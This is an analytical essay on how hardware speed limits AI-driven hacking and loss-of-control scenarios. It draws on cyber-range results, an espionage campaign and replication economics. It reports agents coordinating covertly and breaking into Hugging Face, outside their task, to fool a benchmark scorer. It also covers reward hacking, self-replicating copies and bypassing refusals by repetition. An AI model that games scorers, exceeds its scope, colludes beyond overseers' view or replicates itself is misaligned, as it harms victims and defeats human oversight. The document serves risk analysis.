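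The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers exploiting known flaws quickly, and say that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck's figures for the first month after publication are more reassuring. Attackers began using about 200 flaws within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

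Defenders' deadlines are getting shorter as well. VulnCheck notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. The workstation needs three hours per success, which leaves time before that deadline to turn a crash into something more useful to an attacker, but the laptop needs ten days and would miss it.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company is cutting the time between reporting a flaw privately and making it public from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. This gives maintainers more reason to hurry, and anyone secretly using the flaw may lose it sooner. But if maintainers miss the deadline, attackers who search slowly get a description of an unpatched flaw.

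Attackers who use known flaws therefore have to act before owners update their machines, and a good private machine is fast enough to make this possible. K3 on a laptop is too slow for attacks in the first days, when the most machines are vulnerable, but it can still be used against machines whose owners take months to update.

### Neglected software

Some owners never update their software. Nearly 30% of the flaws in VulnCheck's table had been public for over a year before anyone saw attackers using them. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock's data from honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, showed attackers still trying to exploit flaws published from 2017 to 2019. Most of these attempts may fail, but attackers would have little reason to continue if none worked.

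Slow hardware doesn't protect anyone here, because H may be many years. But AI may provide little uplift for an old, well-known flaw, since attack tools for it often circulate already and an attacker who has one doesn't need a model.

The uplift is larger for obscure software that nobody has thought worth studying. A third of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's report were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. Anthropic says many encryption methods have also had less scrutiny than they deserve. Someone interested in one such product can have a model on a workstation, or a smaller one on a good laptop, examine it for months with little risk that a faster searcher finds a flaw first. If the product is no longer maintained, a defender who finds the flaw can only warn users to replace it.

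## Breaking into a defended network

Breaking into a company's network means working on machines that other people own and watch. A failed step may set off an alarm, and the owners can then shut the intruder out, whereas an offline search for flaws can fail a hundred times without anyone knowing.

Each step of an intrusion also depends on what the intruder learned in the previous one. An intruder usually gains a foothold on one machine, looks around, finds a way into other machines, and repeats this until the valuable data is within reach. Running the AI on ten slow computers therefore can't finish one intrusion ten times as fast as running it on one.

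Small errors add up in an intrusion, as in any long agent run. An intruder who gets each step right 93% of the time completes a 32-step attack about 10% of the time. At 98.4% per step, this rises to 60%.

### Which parts have a clock

Preparing an attack doesn't require fast inference, because the target doesn't know anyone is interested. The attacker can read about the company, study copies of its software and write programs at any speed, although somebody may patch a flaw before the attacker uses it. The intruder also no longer needs to act faster than the defenders after copying data to a private machine. A slow model can then read the data for months, although stolen passwords go out of date.

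The intruder is under time pressure while connected to the target, because defenders may notice unusual activity. An administrator may also cut off the intruder's access unknowingly, such as by installing an update, changing a password or switching off an old server. Hardware speed therefore matters mainly while the intruder is connected, and how much it matters depends on how many tokens that part of the attack takes.

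### How far open models get

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. Each run on the cyber range could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking.

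The open models did better on 70 narrower tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep track of a long job, and the results don't show which.

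The open models were cheaper as well. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards, and CAISI and AISI tested it together on the same range (CAISI, 2026). The table also includes AISI's earlier results for two closed models.

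| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 16 | none |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | none |

K3 probably failed more often at some steps in the chain than at others. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished one attempt in ten would complete about 12 steps on average, but K3 completed 17. A few later steps may have stopped it repeatedly, and a faster machine doesn't help with a step the model can't do. CAISI also tested a relevant skill, turning known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser into full control. K3 succeeded with none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded with 20 on average.

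The Last Ones is an easy target. Its designers planted a route for the attacker, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. K3's one success is good evidence that an open model can attack a small, badly protected network, but weak evidence about whether it could attack a well-run one.

### What extra tokens buy

A slow machine can make up for its low speed by running longer, if the model uses the extra tokens well. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, while older ones gained less. The models needed more than 10 million tokens, and up to 50 million, to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks.

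AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ c + b × log₂(tokens)

Here c is a constant, and b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times, so b is about 5.4 points.

Under this rule, slow hardware lowers the success rate only when there is a deadline, because otherwise the slower machine eventually uses the same 50 million tokens. With a deadline, each halving of speed lowers the success rate by b points. Suppose a hosted model writing 200 tokens per second has just enough time to use all 50 million. If the total shrinks in proportion to writing speed, a workstation would use about 5.4 million tokens and succeed about 13% of the time instead of 30%. A laptop running K3 would use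 some 80,000 tokens, too few for the rule to give a meaningful estimate.

Waiting longer also brings diminishing returns. Someone who has waited two days for a run must wait two more for another 5.4 points, and then four more for the next 5.4. AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows and later rises, because extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Starting again is then a better use of the machine. On a live network, though, defenders may have noticed the first attempt.

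### How long 100 million tokens take

If a model generated all 100 million tokens of a range run, the workstation would take about 54 days at 21.5 tokens per second, and the laptop would take 9.6 years.

Those are upper limits, because most of an agent's token count is usually old text, which a machine can hold in memory instead of rereading. AISI's post gives only the total, so any split between new and old text is an assumption.

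We can start from Zheng and colleagues' software agents, which wrote 155 tokens per turn and got back 332 from their tools. If the history averaged 15,000 tokens, about 1% of the tokens in each turn would be writing, 2% new reading and 97% old text. AISI's agents may have carried longer histories, which would lower the shares of writing and new reading, or reasoned more at each turn, which would raise the share of writing.

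V4-Pro's price also suggests that most of the tokens were old text. At $1.19 for 100 million tokens, the average was about 1.2 cents per million, while the lowest cost SemiAnalysis measured for K3 on rented chips was 8 cents per million. The comparison is rough because V4-Pro is a smaller model and should be cheaper to run.

| Assumed make-up of the 100 million tokens | Workstation | 64 GB laptop running K3 |
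|---|---|---|
| All written | 54 days | 9.6 years |
| 10% written, 10% newly read, 80% held in memory | 5.6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1% written, 2% newly read, 97% held in memory | 14 hours | 12 weeks |
| The same, but the machine rereads the 97% | 29 to 39 hours | 6.8 years |

The figures for the workstation assume that it reads short tool results at 500 tokens per second and long histories at 1,070 to 1,800. None of the figures include the time the agent's tools take to run.

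With the 1% split, the workstation is faster than the human expert, who would need 20 hours. If the model wrote and newly read ten times as much, the run would still take under six days. The laptop would take months under any of these assumptions.

Failed attempts add to this time. K3 finished one attempt in ten, so a success takes ten runs on average, or about six days at workstation speed and 2.3 years on the laptop. Six days is optimistic for K3 itself, because its published weights take up 1.42 TB and the workstation has only 1.15 TB of memory. The owner would have to compress the model or buy more memory.

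### Racing the defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests with AI agents as defenders, which watched the network and could respond to an attack. On a simulated business network, one model detected the attacker after about two hours. A smaller model, which an organisation can run on its own machines, did so in about 20 minutes.

The laptop takes 20 minutes to complete an agent turn like those in Zheng and colleagues' tasks, and the workstation takes about 8 seconds. By the time the quicker defender noticed something, the laptop would have completed one turn and the workstation about 150. After two hours, they would have completed 6 and about 900. A run with a million written tokens has some 6,500 such turns, so both machines would be far from finished.

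But those detection times come from attackers working at full speed. Defenders need some activity to notice, and the laptop would take two days to complete the 150 turns that the workstation gets through in 20 minutes. An intruder faces one risk that grows with time and another that grows with the number of actions. If the two are independent, then

chance of keeping access = 2^(−T/H) × (1 − a)^m

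T is the time the intruder spends inside the network, and H is the time in which half of all intruders would lose access regardless of their actions. The intruder takes m visible actions, each with probability a of exposing it. Slow hardware increases T but leaves m unchanged.

Suppose an intrusion involves 200 visible actions, each with a 0.5% chance of detection, and H is 30 days. The workstation spends 14 hours inside the network and has a 36% chance of keeping its access. The laptop spends 12 weeks inside and has a 5% chance.

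A slow intruder may also be harder to notice, because a few actions a day stand out less than a burst of hundreds. If that halved the chance of detection per action, the laptop's chance of success would still be only 9%. But on a neglected network where H is a year, it would be 52%, higher than the workstation's 37%. These inputs are invented, but they show that slowness could help an intruder where defenders rely on spotting unusual activity and seldom change anything.

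Current models don't seem especially good at staying hidden. In tests on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks, AI attackers left warning signals when they faced defences, varied a lot from run to run and struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attack tasks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion tasks.

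### Better-protected networks

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three of them, and compares the newest Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

- On a small network with antivirus software on every machine, where the model started inside, Kimi completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2.
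- On a stricter version, where the model started outside with only a vulnerable website to attack, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did.
- On the hardest range, Zero Energy, both models failed in all 12 attempts.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, and runs were limited to 200 million tokens. If failed runs cost as much, each success on the stricter network cost about $420. A run that used all 200 million tokens would take about 28 hours on the workstation with the 1% split, assuming the workstation could run the new model at the same speed. It would take about 24 weeks on the laptop.

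Two closed OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, which AISI designed without a planted route and with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

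The test had no security team responding to alerts. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, much as if someone had already broken in. Even the fastest run would have been too slow against a defender who reacted within two hours. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. The results may differ because Irregular's tests were stricter than Zero Energy, or because of the extra access.

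Nobody can download GPT-6.2 Astra, so private hardware isn't yet the limit on using it this way. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to match the capabilities of today's best closed models during 2027. The newest Kimi model came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the 4-to-7-month lag AISI estimated in July.

### An espionage campaign at several operations per second

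A real campaign better shows the speed attackers choose when they have fast inference. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

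At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of multiple operations per second. If that means two operations per second, and each was one agent turn of the usual size, the model had to generate 310 tokens per second. That would take nine workstations running six requests each, or about 2,350 laptops running K3.

The attackers probably didn't need that rate for any one victim. Two operations per second across 30 targets is one operation per target every 15 seconds. The workstation needs 8 seconds per turn, so it could keep up with a single target and attack the others later. A model turn can also start a program that performs many operations by itself, in which case the model needs to write less than this estimate assumes.

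Anthropic also gives typical times for two parts of the campaign. The first runs from scanning a target to gaining a foothold and exploring the internal network. The second covers taking data from a database and sorting it. The table converts these times by assuming that Claude wrote 60 tokens per second the whole time.

| Part of the intrusion | Claude | Human review | Workstation | Laptop running K3 |
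|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scanning to exploring the internal network | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 11 hours | 8 to 30 days |
| Taking and sorting data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 6 to 17 hours | 15 to 45 days |

Claude spent some of its hours running scans and copying files, which would take just as long with a slower model, so the table probably overstates the workstation's delay. On the laptop, the model also reads text slowly, which tends to make the table understate the delay.

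The workstation would finish within a day or two. The attackers worked in sessions that spanned several days, so they evidently didn't expect every target to throw them out within hours. An attacker using the laptop would have to keep access for weeks.

Claude's unreliability was also a problem for the attackers. It often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. People had to check its results, and a faster machine wouldn't have made those results more reliable.

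### Renting speed for the live part

An attacker who finds private hardware too slow can rent something faster. At 200 tokens per second, a million written tokens take 83 minutes. If K3 needs eight B300 chips, renting them for a day would cost between $434 and $576 at SemiAnalysis' prices. Hosted services cost even less, with AISI runs costing $46 and $1.19. Safeguards interfered very little. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request overcame the refusal.

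Preparation has no deadline, so an attacker could also do most of the work privately and rent chips only for the hours spent inside the target's network. The rental would still leave an account and a payment record, but it would last a much shorter time.

Attackers who use someone else's service still risk being detected by the provider. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign on its own systems in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. If the group had run an open model on its own workstations, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and detection would have depended on the 30 targets.

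## Models running outside their developer's control

Anthropic could end the espionage campaign by closing accounts, because people had launched it and Claude ran on a service that Anthropic controlled. "Loss of control" covers cases where an AI system pursues something that nobody responsible for it approved, or where people can no longer stop or correct it. Three scenarios go by that name, and they need very different hardware:

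- A model acts against its developer while running on the developer's own machines.
- A copy of a model runs somewhere else, pays for its own computing and makes more copies.
- AI systems speed up AI research until people can't keep up with it.

### Acting from inside the data centre

In the first scenario, the model stays in the data centre, where it already runs on fast chips that the developer pays for, so the speed of laptops and workstations makes no difference. It may also have access to the company's code and tools, because its ordinary work requires them.

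A harmful act can also take very few tokens. The software agents that Zheng and colleagues recorded wrote 155 tokens per turn, which is enough to delete records or change a few lines of a program. A hosted model writing 200 tokens per second produces that much in under a second, and Kimi K3 on the laptop would need only eight minutes. Planning the act may take many more tokens, but a model can plan during an assigned task.

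A model's motive for doing this is less obvious. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a May 2026 investigation of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside an AI company without permission. It suggests that the motive could come from training. Developers reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved, which models can sometimes do by cheating. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. On this account, a hard task and a reward for seeming to finish it are enough to motivate a rogue deployment, even if the model has no goal of being free.

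### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

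The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the way the task requires, and agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

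Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent later became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. When the attack began to work on July 11, 533 agents had already been active on the board for several hours. More than 90% of them joined in, although they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

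This is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without human direction, but weaker evidence about how much they gain by doing so. METR believes the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also had only six days at OpenAI and relied on other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. The agents in the group were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to escape.

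Slow machines couldn't have kept up this pace. The first 53 agents averaged 22 messages each in three hours, while K3 on a laptop completes about nine agent turns in that time. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged 3 million tokens, all written by the agents, the workstation would take 39 hours to produce one and more than five years to produce 1,200.

Fast hardware also helps the investigators. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens per minute. At that rate, one pass through 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each takes about ten minutes, compared with 25 days on the workstation.

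The developer also owns the machines in this scenario, so it can stop every agent on them if it notices in time and the agents haven't copied themselves elsewhere. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

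### How a copy could spread

In the second scenario, which researchers call rogue replication, a copy of the model runs elsewhere, and hardware matters a great deal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the steps this would take.

**Obtaining weights.** An open-weight model can simply download its weights. A closed model would have to get its own weights out of the company or recreate them, and might then need specialised machines to run on, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out. The files are also large enough to be slow to transfer. K3's published weights would take 32 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection.

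**Acquiring compute.** The copy has to rent, buy or steal a machine. Renting requires payment, and an AI system has no legal identity to open a bank account. Qu and colleagues expect it to use digital currency, which some providers accept. Stealing requires hacking skill, and open models can already break into small, badly protected networks in tests.

A copy that earns enough to cover its own costs no longer depends on a sponsor. But shutting down the one machine it runs on still stops it, however much money it has.

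**Growing.** Copies that can set up further copies survive the loss of any one machine. They persist as a group only if

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts of such a system already exist, though they concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite a benchmark of real freelance projects on which even a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That result is now too old to be good evidence about current models.

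*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but that current systems may have no lasting motive to do so. A person could supply the motive by launching a self-funding agent, for profit or as an experiment, and then leaving it to run unsupervised.

### Whether one copy can pay for itself

A copy on its own machine breaks even when

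income per token × tokens per day ≥ hardware cost per day + electricity per day

The calculation below spreads each machine's price over three years. It uses the same $4,000 laptop, electricity price and power draws as the earlier sections. The assumed price of the whole workstation is $35,000, about half of it for memory.

| | 64 GB laptop, Kimi K3 | Workstation, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per day | 28,500 | 1.86 million |
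| Hardware cost per day | $3.65 | $32 |
| Electricity per day | $0.18 | $3.60 |
| Income needed per million tokens | $134 | $19 |
| Daily income at $50 per million tokens | $1.43 | $93 |
| Daily income at $0.31 per million tokens | less than 1 cent | $0.58 |

The $50 comes from Willison (2026), who calculated that 300 billion tokens written by GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at OpenAI's public prices. Few customers would pay an anonymous seller more than $50 for slower text from a weaker model, so it is a reasonable price ceiling for honest sales. The $0.31 is the cost SemiAnalysis found for generating K3's text quickly on rented chips, and competition should push the price of an open model's text down towards its cost.

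The laptop loses money even at the highest price. The workstation makes $57 a day at $50 per million tokens, but at $0.31 its revenue doesn't cover its electricity. It would break even only if at least 38% of its output sold at the price of a leading closed model, and that figure leaves out the time spent reading, reasoning and redoing failed work.

An agent's actual earnings may differ from token prices. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. If a post takes 1,000 tokens, the laptop can generate 28 a day and earn $2.85, still less than its daily cost. The workstation can generate all 2,000 in 26 hours, but $200 a week doesn't cover its weekly cost of $249. An agent using one of the cheap hosted services that Qu and colleagues mention, at about a dollar an hour, would spend $168 a week and have $32 left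 for everything else.

Crime could pay better, because the amount a victim loses doesn't depend on the price of tokens. The laptop costs about $1,400 a year to own and run, so $1,000 from one fraud victim would cover more than eight months. It is fast enough to keep up one or two friendships by text.

Costs also change if somebody else pays for the machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that spreads between computers and runs open-weight models on the ones it has taken over. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, so the break-even formula no longer limits the program's spread. Hardware still limits which model it can use. Most office computers don't have a terabyte of free disk space for K3, let alone a terabyte of memory, so a model that spread this way would have to be much smaller than K3 or keep to unusually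 powerful machines.

### From one copy to many

A model that breaks even can keep one copy running, but it needs a surplus to buy hardware for more. At $50 per million tokens, a copy on the workstation earns about $89 a day after electricity, so it takes 392 days to earn the price of a second workstation. Assuming copies are shut down at a constant rate, their number grows only if half of them survive for more than about nine months. A copy on the laptop takes almost nine years to earn the price of another laptop, so half of the copies would have to survive for more than six years, and few laptops stay in use that long.

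Slow hardware also gives defenders more time during each attempt to add a copy. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this with an equation from population biology. In each period, a fraction μ of the agents disappears. Each remaining agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. The population grows only if

q > μ / κ

Suppose 2% of agents disappear each day and each successful attempt adds one agent. If an attempt takes a day on the workstation, it needs a 2% success rate to keep the number of agents from falling. If the same attempt takes 65 days on the laptop, 73% of the agents disappear in the meantime, so it needs a 73% success rate.

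In this version of the model, the number of agents at the start doesn't matter. It does matter if agents work together, because a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka then find a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of agents, N_ref is its size, p_crit is the success rate needed to replace losses, and β measures how much agents gain from cooperating. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time. With β at 0.035, it would take about 463 agents to reach that rate, so a safety test on 16 would wrongly suggest that the model can't spread.

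The threshold is very sensitive to β. Halving it raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near the threshold. OpenAI's published tests of cooperating agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16, so nobody outside the company can estimate β for the numbers involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The model also assumes that a successful group adds agents in proportion to its size and never runs short of computers. That is generous to the agents, since machines able to run a large model are scarce. (Ord makes a related point, that the more computing each copy needs, the fewer copies a given stock of chips can run.)

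Sceptics therefore have a good case against fast growth on slow hardware. A copy can't plug in a machine or sign for a delivery. Its suppliers can cut it off, and it competes for customers with the same model running on better chips. Those who worry about replication can accept all this and reply that the copies don't have to be profitable. A person could subsidise them, or they could run on stolen machines. Once they are spread across many hosts, no single company or government can switch them all off.

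### Copies that wait

K3's weights fit on a disk, where they use no electricity and produce no activity for anyone to notice. A copy could stay in storage, with no running costs, until hardware that can run it quickly is cheap. A slow copy could also keep running at a loss or on very little income. At 20 minutes per agent turn, the laptop completes about 26,000 turns a year, which is plenty to answer a few messages a day and keep an account open.

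Slow hardware doesn't prevent this kind of survival, but the copy could wait a long time for faster hardware. Laptops would have to become 65 times as fast to match the workstation, which is about six doublings. If each doubling took two years, the copy would wait 12 years, and possibly longer because memory has recently become more expensive. By then anyone could probably download a far better model, and defenders would have better ones too. An old copy of an open model would therefore add almost nothing to the danger, but a stolen copy of a closed model might add more if it had abilities or aims that public models still lacked.

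A model stored on disk also can't start itself, so a dormant copy is a threat only if a person or another program is monitoring for when to start it.

### AI research at a scale people can't read

The third scenario takes place in the laboratories' data centres, with the developer's approval, and its danger comes from volume. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an idea of the scale already possible. The company's AI agents solved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

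That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent at the same speed. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the work. An easier problem, on fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or seven months for one agent.

The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 41 tokens per second each. That is only about twice workstation speed, so the number of agents set this effort apart. A single workstation would take 192 years to write as much, and the K3 laptop would take 12,500 years. Nearly 12,000 workstations running six requests each could match the total in 88 hours, but their memory alone would cost $185 million to $246 million. Each agent would also write at a seventh of the original speed, which would delay any work whose steps depend on one another.

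A data centre does this far more cheaply. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This is consistent with Willison's price, which puts 130 billion tokens at $6.5 million. At SemiAnalysis' rates for K3, about 50 to 200 B300 chips could generate that many tokens in the same time, although long agent histories would raise the number of chips needed. Slow consumer hardware keeps hobbyists from running research on this scale but does not slow laboratories.

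People can't read output on this scale. At 250 words a minute, one person would need over 700 years without a break to read 130 billion tokens. A harmful instruction of 155 tokens would be about one part in 840 million. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a computer can check the finished proof. Here, the formal write-up and check took 17 hours. But no comparable program can check whether a new AI model has the goals its developers intended.

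The laboratories already use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If the full $23,000 went on output tokens at $50 per million, a workstation would take eight months to generate what one of these users consumed in a day.

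Agents have also become better at finishing research tasks without help. OpenAI estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

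Eight times as much code doesn't mean research moves eight times as fast. If AI makes a share f of the work a times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

If coding were half of the work and became eight times faster, research would become only 1.8 times faster. This is the core of the sceptics' argument, and OpenAI's own data support it. Agents do very little of the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Experiments also need chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

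The same formula worries some researchers because f, the share of the work that agents speed up, is rising. If agents made 95% of the work eight times faster, research would speed up about sixfold. If they made it 100 times faster, research would speed up almost 17-fold. Most of the gain comes when little human work remains, so a modest speedup today is poor evidence that the next one will be modest. The people left in the process would also be under the most pressure at that point, since they would be the main source of delay.

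Some of this worry comes from inside the laboratories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

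Limits on the laboratories' own machines can slow this scenario, and OpenAI has published a small example. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models, so the total OpenAI used for this kind of training hardly changed.

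## What limits on chips and model weights can prevent

OpenAI could restrict a model within days because it owns the machines that run it. Governments that want to limit everyone else have four main options. They can restrict who buys AI chips, regulate models that took a lot of computing power to train, require companies to protect their weights from theft, or limit the release of open weights. These measures affect which chips and models people can get from now on, and how soon, but not what a workstation can do with a model its owner has already downloaded.

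### Export controls on chips

Export controls restrict sales of the most powerful data-centre chips to certain countries. They do most to slow work that needs many chips at once, such as training a new model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz summarise a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown on why such delays are temporary.

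Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper for two reasons. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both trends run together, the cost halves every

1 / (1/24 + 1/9) = 6.5 months

In their main example, which fits this rate, the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy halved about every six months, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

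Falling costs let more people afford a given capability, which Heim and Pilz call the access effect. They also let the biggest spenders get more for their money, which they call the performance effect, so the leaders keep advancing as capabilities spread. At the rate above, costs must halve 6.6 times, which takes about three and a half years, before a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can reach the leader's present level. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments use this period to prepare, partly by building defences with the leaders' stronger models. They warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

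By the same arithmetic, an export control that made computing ten times as expensive would delay a capability by about 22 months. This estimate is very rough, since the rates are old and one comes from image recognition. It also applies only to people who train their own models, because anyone who can download the weights avoids both the training cost and the delay.

Export controls also don't prevent most of what people do with a model once they have it. One workstation could write the text for any of the phishing and bot campaigns that Puri simulated, and many ordinary workloads need more computing than those campaigns. OpenAI's fluid-flow project used 130 billion tokens, but even that would take only 50 to 200 data-centre chips running Kimi K3, few enough to rent.

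In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should track advanced chips, guard the weights of the most capable models and require safeguards on models the public can use. They model this wider programme on nuclear nonproliferation, in which rival states have cooperated to keep fissile material from terrorists because terrorists with nuclear weapons would endanger them all.

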